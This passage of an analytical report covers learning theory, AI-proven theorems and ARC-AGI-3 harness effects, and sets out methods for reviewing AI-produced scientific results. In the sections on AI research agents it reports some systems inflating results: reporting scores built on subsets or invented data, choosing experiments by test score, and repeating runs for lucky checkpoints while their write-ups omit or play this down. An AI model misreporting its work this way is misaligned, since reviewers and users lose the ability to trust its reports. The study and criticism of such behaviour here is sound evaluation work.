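Theorists have their own candidate for a learner that needs only generic structure. The no-free-lunch theorem gives every possible world equal weight, and an obvious reply is to give simple worlds more. Ray Solomonoff worked out a general way of doing this in the 1960s. Take some programming language, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given pattern. This number is the pattern's Kolmogorov complexity. Then give each pattern a prior weight of about

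2^(−K)

A pattern that needs a 50-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of one that needs a 60-bit program. As data come in, the learner drops programs whose output doesn't match them and predicts from the rest.

This learner gives every computable pattern some weight, so unlike a program with a fixed library of operations, it can eventually find any law that a computer could simulate. Solomonoff proved that the sum of the learner's squared prediction errors over an endless sequence stays below a limit proportional to the K of the true pattern. But no computer can carry out the method exactly, because no program can compute K for every pattern.

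K also depends on the language. Somebody could design a programming language in which Kepler's third law is a single symbol, or one in which it takes pages. The usual reply is that the difference has a limit. If an interpreter for language B, written in language A, takes c bits, then

K in A ≤ K in B + c

for every pattern, because one can always put the interpreter in front of the program. The constant c does not grow with the amount of data, so it eventually stops mattering.

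Data can take a long time to outweigh the choice of language. If c is 1,000 bits, a law's prior weight can differ between the two languages by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. An observation that is twice as likely under the right law as under its rival makes up for one bit, so it would take 1,000 such observations to cancel the difference. The periods of thirteen planets, measured to four digits, amount to only about 170 bits. With a table that small, a person's choice of language could determine which law wins.

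Goldblum and colleagues argue that in practice a preference for simplicity is enough for a wide range of problems. Fewer than one in 500,000 random bit strings can be produced by a program even 20 bits shorter than the string itself. From this they derive a new no-free-lunch theorem: if the labels are random, then with high probability no network of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing on a large enough data set. They also used trained networks to compress the labels of real tabular and image data sets, and most shrank well below the length that random labels would need. The data people collect are therefore very unlike the data that make learning impossible.

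Goldblum and colleagues also argue that neural networks favour simple patterns even outside the subjects people designed them for. They took tables about advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged the numbers as if they were pixels, and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks predicted well, although the "images" had no spatial structure. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially more probability to number sequences that a short formula can generate, and this effect was stronger in larger versions. Untrained language models with random settings also gave higher probability to simple sequences. This result is the strongest evidence, because no human text had shaped those models.

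A standard bound shows how much simplicity helps. With probability 1 − δ, a rule whose shortest program has K bits satisfies

true error ≤ error on the examples + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of examples. Suppose a rule of 1,000 bits fits every example, and take δ as 0.05. With 100,000 examples, its true error is at most 5.9 per cent. Add 1,000 bits for an unhelpful language and the limit rises only to 8.3 per cent. With 1,000 examples, the original limit is 59 per cent, which is no better than tossing a coin. So the guarantee is useful where data are plentiful, and the famous cases of law discovery had very little data. It also covers only new cases drawn in the same way as the examples, whereas a law has to hold for cases of other kinds, as Kepler's third law did for Neptune.

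The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg had already challenged the theory behind this reply in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016). Some writers present Solomonoff's method as a proof that one should prefer simple hypotheses. Sterkenburg's answer runs roughly as follows:

1. Solomonoff's predictions are the same as those of a learner that averages over all computable patterns, with some positive weight for each.
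2. Changing the programming language amounts to changing the weights.
3. The guarantee of eventual success holds for any of these sets of weights, because it needs only that the true pattern is computable and so has some weight.
4. The assumption behind the guarantee is therefore that the world is computable, not that it is simple.

On this view, Solomonoff's learner also has an extremely broad bias that somebody must choose and defend. The argument is convincing against a proof of Occam's razor. It is weaker against Goldblum and colleagues, who rely on the observation that real data sets are compressible and don't need to prove that they must be.

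Their evidence has a more practical weakness. Somebody chose the columns in the airline table expecting them to be relevant to delays, and that choice may account for part of the simplicity the networks found. PySR also prefers short formulas, but it recovered far fewer laws when Matsubara and colleagues added irrelevant columns.

### Theorems proved in 2026

The best evidence for the claim that learners need nothing hand-made for the task came in 2026, when general-purpose models proved major open theorems. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow with an outside force. It also mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, Anthropic's language model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3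 benchmark* (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. People dispute the credit for some of these results, but the proofs are new, so a model that learns from text can evidently go beyond what the text contains.

First Proof (2026) gives a better idea of what such models can do alone. It tested five systems on ten research problems, with 24 hours each and no human input, and thirty experts graded the answers. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, which academics built around the same model, solved nine for $1,888. So the model solved most of the problems alone, and some combination of added software and computation accounted for two more.

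These systems still received a great deal from people. Their training text contained centuries of mathematics, with its definitions, notation and methods of proof, so the results don't support the claim that generic structure is enough. People also stated the problems, and for First Proof they chose ones with known solutions of at most 12 pages.

Mathematics also has an unusually good scoring rule. A program called a proof checker can verify each step of a proof written in a formal language, even if nobody has seen the proof before. No such program exists for laws of nature. A formula can fit every measurement so far and still be wrong, like Heeffer's quadratic for the planets.

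The Navier–Stokes equations are a physical law that Claude-Louis Navier, George Gabriel Stokes and others worked out in the nineteenth century. To do so, they had to decide to treat a fluid as continuous and to describe its internal friction with a single number. OpenAI's system started with the finished equations and proved something about their solutions.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, leaves more of this earlier work to the model. It consists of small games without instructions. At each step, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a set of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player has to find out which cells form an object, what the actions do and what the goal is. A score of 100 per cent means completing every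 level in no more actions than a typical person needs.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in one set-up and 70.3 per cent in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The model keeps only the notes it writes in the standard set-up, while the software in the adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The table gives the scores in per cent. The first row is from ARC Prize and the others are from Faisal.

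| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

This amounts to an ablation of memory. The added memory raises scores by between 30 and 48 percentage points, even though it contains nothing about any particular game and is about as generic as structure can be. It can also replace some of the model's reasoning. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2 per cent in the standard set-up and 96.7 per cent in the adapted one.

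OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which score to report. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent because the official software discarded its reasoning after every action, as The Decoder explains. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the software around it. ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison needs the same software for everyone. It now reports both scores, which is more informative because the gap between them measures how much the software contributes.

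Zeng and colleagues' software, Schema, supplies a method as well as memory. It tells a model to work as a physicist would: first decide what the objects and variables are, then write the game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and plan with it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent without Schema and 95.4 per cent with it. Part of the increase came from rerunning the weakest games at a higher setting and keeping the better result, but the model was unchanged. By September, GPT-6 Astra was doing something similar without Schema, writing compact, code-like notes on the objects, their positions, the rules and the planned moves.

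Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this "*extraordinarily* vindicating", having argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. The result supports his view that such models are useful. Sutton would also have predicted it, since a general learner supplied a piece of structure that people had been adding by hand. How OpenAI got the model to do this is unknown, as Marcus complains, so people may have trained it specifically to write such notes.

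Hand-made structure still has the one advantage of low cost. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a program without neural networks that searches for short programs using patterns its designers supplied. A version of it rediscovers differential equations. On the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test, it scored 13.3 per cent at $0.000035 per puzzle. The winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25 per cent on that test's private puzzles. Sutton's essay would lead one to expect both results.

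ARC-AGI-3 is closer to law discovery than theorem proving, because the rules are hidden and the player has to experiment. It supports the claim that a general model can find such rules with nothing hand-made for the game. It doesn't show that generic structure is enough, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what the model had learned beforehand. The games are also simpler than nature, because their rules are exact, with no noise, and ARC Prize built them from "core knowledge priors", which are basic ideas about things such as objects and numbers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 as solvable by people with no prior training, but those people had a lifetime's experience of objects. In physics, discovering a law may require a concept that nobody has yet. ARC Prize is designing its next test around what it calls the "invention gap", the difference between applying known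 ideas and creating new ones.

### What rediscovery can and can't show

Researchers have used both successful and failed rediscoveries of known laws to judge whether to trust a method to find new ones. Lemos and colleagues write that recovering Newton's law of gravity validates their method as one that "can discover unknown laws". Liu's group writes that if general-purpose networks can't recover the known laws of mechanics, people are unlikely to trust them with unknown ones.

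A system's success on a test is weak evidence that it can make new discoveries if the set-up also lets many incapable systems pass. Suppose that 90 per cent of capable systems would pass a test, but 60 per cent of incapable ones would too, because people who knew the answer had chosen the columns, the units and the tolerance. If a system had a 10 per cent chance of being capable before the test, a pass raises that chance to only 14 per cent. The law may also be in a language model's training text, which would make a pass even less informative.

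Failing a test is weak evidence that a system is incapable if capable systems would often fail it too. The orbit transformer had little or no information about the planets' masses, and it received positions as 7,000 unrelated symbols. If 30 per cent of capable systems and 10 per cent of incapable ones would pass such a test, a failure lowers a 10 per cent chance that the system is capable only to about 8 per cent. The transformer was also small and trained only on orbits, so its failure is weak evidence about models that have been trained on most of physics and can run their own experiments.

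Both problems are less serious when nobody knows the law beforehand, because designers can't keep adjusting the set-up until it produces the right law, and the training text can't contain it. The dark-matter formula and the scaling laws that agents improved are therefore better evidence about the discovery of new laws, although in both cases people had already chosen which quantities to relate.

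## Checking scientific results produced by AI

When a system reports a law that nobody knew before, a reviewer can't check it against a textbook. The reviewer has to judge two claims, that the law is correct and that the system found it largely by itself, and either can be true without the other. People who only want to use the law may care only whether it is correct, but anyone deciding whether to trust the system with another problem also needs to know how much of the work people did in advance.

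### Checks on the set-up

A reviewer should start by asking for the code that ran and a full list of supplied structure, with an entry for each of the six places where human choice enters. A written description isn't enough. In Schmidt and Lipson's pendulum paper, for example, every formula passes the score printed in the supplement, so readers can't tell what guided the search. The list should also record when the researchers made each choice. A tolerance they set before seeing any results deserves more trust than one they adjusted until the right law appeared, as Miller and Banerjee did with BACON.7. Someone outside the group can test the list by rebuilding the system from it. If the rebuilt system fails on the same data, the list is probably incomplete.

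Ablations can then show which items mattered. Reviewers should ask for components to be removed in pairs as well as singly, because one component can make up for the loss of another, as in AI Feynman. A system with six removable components has 6 single removals and 15 pairs, so running each version and the complete system five times takes 110 runs. This is easy if each run takes minutes. If each takes days, a reviewer could pick the few pairs whose components are most likely to compensate for each other.

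For language models, the most important thing to remove is often the wording of the problem. LLM-SR's error grew about 200-fold on one problem when researchers took out the description. A reviewer can rename the columns x₁ and x₂ and multiply each by an arbitrary constant. Multiplying the planets' distances by 3.7 and their periods by 0.2 changes the constant in Kepler's third law from 1 to about 0.0008 but leaves the exponents the same, so a system that works from the data can still find them. A language model might still recognize the solar system, because Mercury's distance remains 0.387 times Earth's. Using simulated planets with different relative distances would remove that clue. Scientists also use what they know about the quantities they measure, so it is reasonable for a system to do worse without names. The difference between its scores with and without them shows how much it relied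 on that knowledge.

NewtonBench uses altered laws to prevent recitation, and a reviewer can also use them to test a system that is said to have found a new law. The reviewer keeps the columns, number of rows and noise level of the original data, but computes the values from an invented law. If the system usually recovers such laws, it doesn't depend on a set-up that suits only one answer. The reviewer should also include some tables that contain no law, made by shuffling one column. Schaffer found that BACON's method produced about one false lead for every success, and these tables would reveal a similar weakness. Suppose a system reports a law for 18 of 20 tables that contain one and for 6 of 20 shuffled tables. It is then only three times as likely to report a law when there is one as when there isn't. A reviewer who thought the chance of a real law was 50 per cent should raise it to 75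 per cent after the system reports one.

Finally, the reviewer should test the formula outside the range of the data that produced it. For example, when Schmidt and Lipson's program could not use sine and cosine, it described the part of a pendulum's energy that depends on the angle θ as 9.71θ² − 0.70θ⁴. The exact expression, measured from the bottom of the swing, is 19.6(1 − cos θ). At 1 radian, or 57 degrees, both give 9.01. At 3 radians, close to the top of the circle, the program's formula gives 30.7 and the exact expression gives 39.0. The designers should commit to a formula before somebody else chooses where to test it.

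### Choices that the system makes itself

BACON's designers chose its data and its tolerances. AI agents that run whole research projects now make many such choices themselves, so a list of what the designers supplied no longer covers all of them. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which plan experiments, run them and write the paper. They invented a task that the systems' models would not have seen in training. The systems had to develop a method for sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red".

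They looked for four problems. The first was in the choice of benchmarks, the data sets on which a researcher tests a method. Each system could choose four from a list of 20. When The AI Scientist v2 was told the best previous score on each, 47 per cent of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18 per cent when it had no scores. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list, whatever they were, in 82 per cent of the runs in which it made a choice.

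Luo and colleagues next tested for leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training. They secretly reversed 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels at random, so a method that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80 or 70 per cent. Neither system looked at the test labels, but The AI Scientist v2 still reported 100 per cent in three of its 20 runs. In those runs it had used a subset of the data or made up new data, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this.

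The third test offered two equally good measures of accuracy. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems picked the more flattering one. But the order in which the instructions listed the measures affected which ones Agent Laboratory reported. With one order, it reported only the first measure in all 20 runs, and with the other, it reported both in 17 of 20.

The clearest failure was selecting experiments after seeing their test scores. A researcher should choose between methods using training and validation data, and use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments to choose from, then reversed the test scores so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. The table shows how often, in per cent, each system picked the experiments with the best and worst training and validation results.

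| System | Best, original scores | Best, reversed scores | Worst, original scores | Worst, reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5 | 43.5 | 1 | 10 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82 | 31.5 | 0 | 49 |

Both systems therefore selected results partly by test score, which makes their reported scores too high. Nobody could detect this from the final paper, because it contains only the selected result.

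Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to find the four problems in a set of projects, half of which contained one. The model was right 51.4 per cent of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74.0 per cent when it also had the logs and code. The researchers recommend that journals and conferences require both logs and code. Even with these, the model wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects. If only one project in ten had a problem, about 22 per cent of its flags would be correct, so an editor should treat a flag as a reason to read the logs and not as a verdict. The study covered only two systems from 2025, and the researchers had inserted some of the problems by hand.

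### Write-ups that overstate the results

Much stronger models had similar problems in 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU hours each to invent a method for training language models. Their methods were compared with SDPO, which people had recently invented and neither model had seen. By a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. After Owen and Bye allowed for the method's slower training and excluded improvements that fell outside the task, the figure was 15 per cent. Fable 5's method produced no gain.

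The models' own papers gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can produce a good score by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its paper mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's paper didn't mention its repeats at all. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

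The logs also helped show where an idea came from. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score with a method based on SDPO. It didn't credit SDPO, but it had searched the starting code for that name. A reviewer without the logs might have taken the method for an independent discovery.

An AI agent can report its results honestly and still produce poor research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering and wrote up their results. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the write-ups as conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results.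 The agents dropped their more exciting claims when experiments failed, and supplied code to reproduce every result.

The problem was the reasoning. One agent tried a few ways of detecting when new data differ from a model's training data, found that they failed, and concluded that no signal inside the model would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent's own automated review had made a similar criticism, but the agents tended to respond to such reviews by adding caveats instead of doing better experiments. David Africa, the other reviewer, thought the results came from "post hoc choices". A list of the choices would have helped these reviewers, but they still needed to know the subject well enough to see that the choices were bad.

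Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, had spent months on their own answers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, and a second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Both companies have since released stronger models.

### Counting the failures

Kirgis and colleagues chose this design partly because of a weakness in ordinary peer review. AI papers take little effort to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the ones that reviewers accept, which hides the failure rate. Trehan and Chopra (2026) set a better example in *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet* by reporting all four of their attempts to have AI agents produce a research paper. Three failed, and one was accepted at a conference for papers with AI systems as first authors.

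When a result rests on data, how much to trust a success also depends on how many other attempts failed. Suppose a useless formula has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. If a system tries 20 such formulas, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. A reviewer who learns only about the one that passed will think the evidence is far stronger than it is.

A mathematical proof is different, because its validity does not depend on how many attempts came before it. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and in October 2026 published manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9 per cent. This rate helps in judging what the model can do, but not whether a particular proof is correct.

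### What a proof checker settles

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Chen (2026) notes in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that the company had warned that results without a formal proof might contain mistakes.

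About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. A Lean file contains the statement of a theorem and its proof, and checking the proof would have caught the sign error. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and however confident the author was.

People still have to check whether the statement is the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

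That mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a theorem began "for all natural numbers a below zero", the checker would accept a proof of practically any conclusion about a, because there are no such numbers. An error in a definition could have the same effect less visibly, and some theorems depend on many definitions. The AI company Axiom used its system to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those for the 26 exceptional groups on the list. The author considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, since most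 misstatements of such an intricate theorem would be false and impossible to prove, but a proof offers less protection against errors that make the statement too easy.

The formal statement may also cover only part of the paper. Xena reports that in around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code didn't state the main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is one of the paper's corollaries, and OpenAI had never said otherwise.

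A more recent example concerns the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to which any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. In December 2026, OpenAI published six papers and a Lean proof that refute it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a single counterexample. One is enough to refute the conjecture, but people have to check separately the papers' claim that there are infinitely many.

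A formal statement can be correct and complete but answer a different question from the one people care about. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that OpenAI's proof seems to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a "controversial loophole". The proof allows an outside force to act on the fluid, which the official wording of the problem permits. Whether a fluid can develop infinite speeds without such a force is a separate question, and a proof checker cannot show which of the two questions matters more.

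Checking can also require resources that few reviewers have. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, and the Xena post describes an attempt to check it that ran out of memory. The check needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic provided. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) agree that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems but warn that a rushed effort to formalize everything would probably do "lasting damage".

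In physics, a proof checker can confirm that elliptical orbits follow from an inverse-square force, but not that gravity is such a force.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A proof checker also can't show where the ideas in a proof came from. A public dispute over this began on the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, and *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) gives both sides. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems and had not published their results. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had pursued a direction it learned about from their work. He was also concerned that private material in Codex, the OpenAI coding tool he had used, might have contributed.

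OpenAI said it had not accessed either researcher's user data while working on the proof. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the two approaches "appear to be different". But the company said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. It acknowledged starting the project on 1 September after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved.

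The proof is valid either way. The dispute is about credit, but it also affects how much of the discovery can be attributed to the system. Even by OpenAI's account, the company had one piece of outside information, a rumour that problems of this kind were within reach. Such a rumour helps in deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on a search, but is little help in constructing a proof. Knowing the other group's method would have helped far more, and having its unpublished work in the training data would have been the most specific kind of contamination. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's system had either.

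Comparing the finished proofs can't fully settle the matter, because two groups that have read the same literature may arrive at similar methods independently, and a group that starts from someone else's hint may finish with a different method. Better evidence would include dated records of the instructions OpenAI gave its agents, the agents' logs from the first day, and an account of which user data went into training. The most direct test would be an ablation, in which OpenAI retrains the model without any data from the two researchers and repeats the search. Only OpenAI could do this, and it would be extremely expensive. Neither Buckmaster's suspicion nor OpenAI's denial can be confirmed until somebody outside the company can examine such records.

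Some mathematicians want clearer rules. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter criticizing AI companies for putting speed ahead of verification, attribution and the sharing of understanding. *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (Scientific American, 2026) describes an earlier dispute in which OpenAI said that it took responsibility for the correctness of its results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. Those standards require giving credit as well as being correct.

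### Reviewers who share the assumptions

People can list only the supplied structure they notice. A planet's distance from the Sun looks like raw data to a modern reader, so a reviewer of BACON might not think to list it, though an astronomer in 1600 would have objected to it at once. Assumptions that designers and reviewers share are the hardest to find, and they can make a wrong result look natural. For example, a reviewer who shared Ptolemy's preference for even steps would have seen nothing wrong with a program that returned a quadratic law of refraction.

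This is a particular worry when language models review work by other language models, because they learn from much the same text. *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?* reports that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated reviewer, scored accepted conference papers only 0.25 points higher on average than rejected ones, while human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, the same tool recommended accepting early drafts of the agents' papers, and the agents gave this too much weight. Both results could be due to poor judgement rather than shared assumptions. But adding more reviewers of the same kind would do little to correct an error they all make, while a historian or a scientist from a neighbouring field might notice it immediately.

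The reverse mistake is to reject a correct result because its variables are unfamiliar. As SciNet and the pendulum videos showed, the data don't determine a unique set. Suppose a system describes each body by a quantity q, which is the square of what we call mass, and describes distance by its inverse, s. Its law of gravity is then

F = G√(q₁q₂) s²

The formula gives exactly the same forces as Newton's, though a physicist might well object to a force that depends on square roots and grows with the square of s. Reviewers can check the match by using both formulas to predict something an instrument can measure, such as where Mars will be in the sky on a given night. If the predictions always agree, the formulas are the same law in different variables, and reviewers can then discuss which version is more convenient.

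### When prediction is enough

One could object to examining the AI's set-up at all. If a formula correctly predicts new measurements and other laboratories get the same results, it seems not to matter whether it came from a general learner or a heavily prepared program. Scientists accept Kepler's third law even though he didn't explain how he thought of it.

The objection is largely right about whether a result is correct. Prediction is enough to establish that when researchers fix the formula before the test, the test covers conditions unlike those that produced the formula, and other people have the means to repeat it. For example, anyone with the computing power can run a new method for training AI models several times alongside the old method and compare the averages, as Epoch AI did in effect when it discounted the models' lucky runs. Somebody can also test a formula for predicting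 a larger AI model's performance by training that model.

Replication is less useful when it repeats the original assumptions. Rerunning a program on the same data shows only that the code works. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested supplied a script that reproduced all their results, and the reviewers still rejected both papers. New data can also repeat the original assumptions. If a second team tested the solar-system network on other years of JPL's orbits, its data would still depend on the law of gravity, which JPL uses to calculate those orbits. To avoid this, the team would need measurements such as the timing of radar signals.

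Researchers also can't use prediction to choose between accounts that agree on every tested case, such as Kepler's and Newton's accounts of a single planet's orbit. Anyone who wants to apply a law to falling apples as well as planets has to test it on apples.

A successful prediction supports the formula, but not the claim that a machine found it alone. That claim affects what people do next, because AI systems can now produce results much faster than people can test them. Suppose a system proposes 100 laws, of which 10 are right, and each takes a laboratory a month to test. If an inexpensive check on the set-up and logs passes 80 per cent of the right laws and 20 per cent of the wrong ones, 26 remain to be tested, including 8 right ones. The laboratory saves 74 months of work but misses two right ones.
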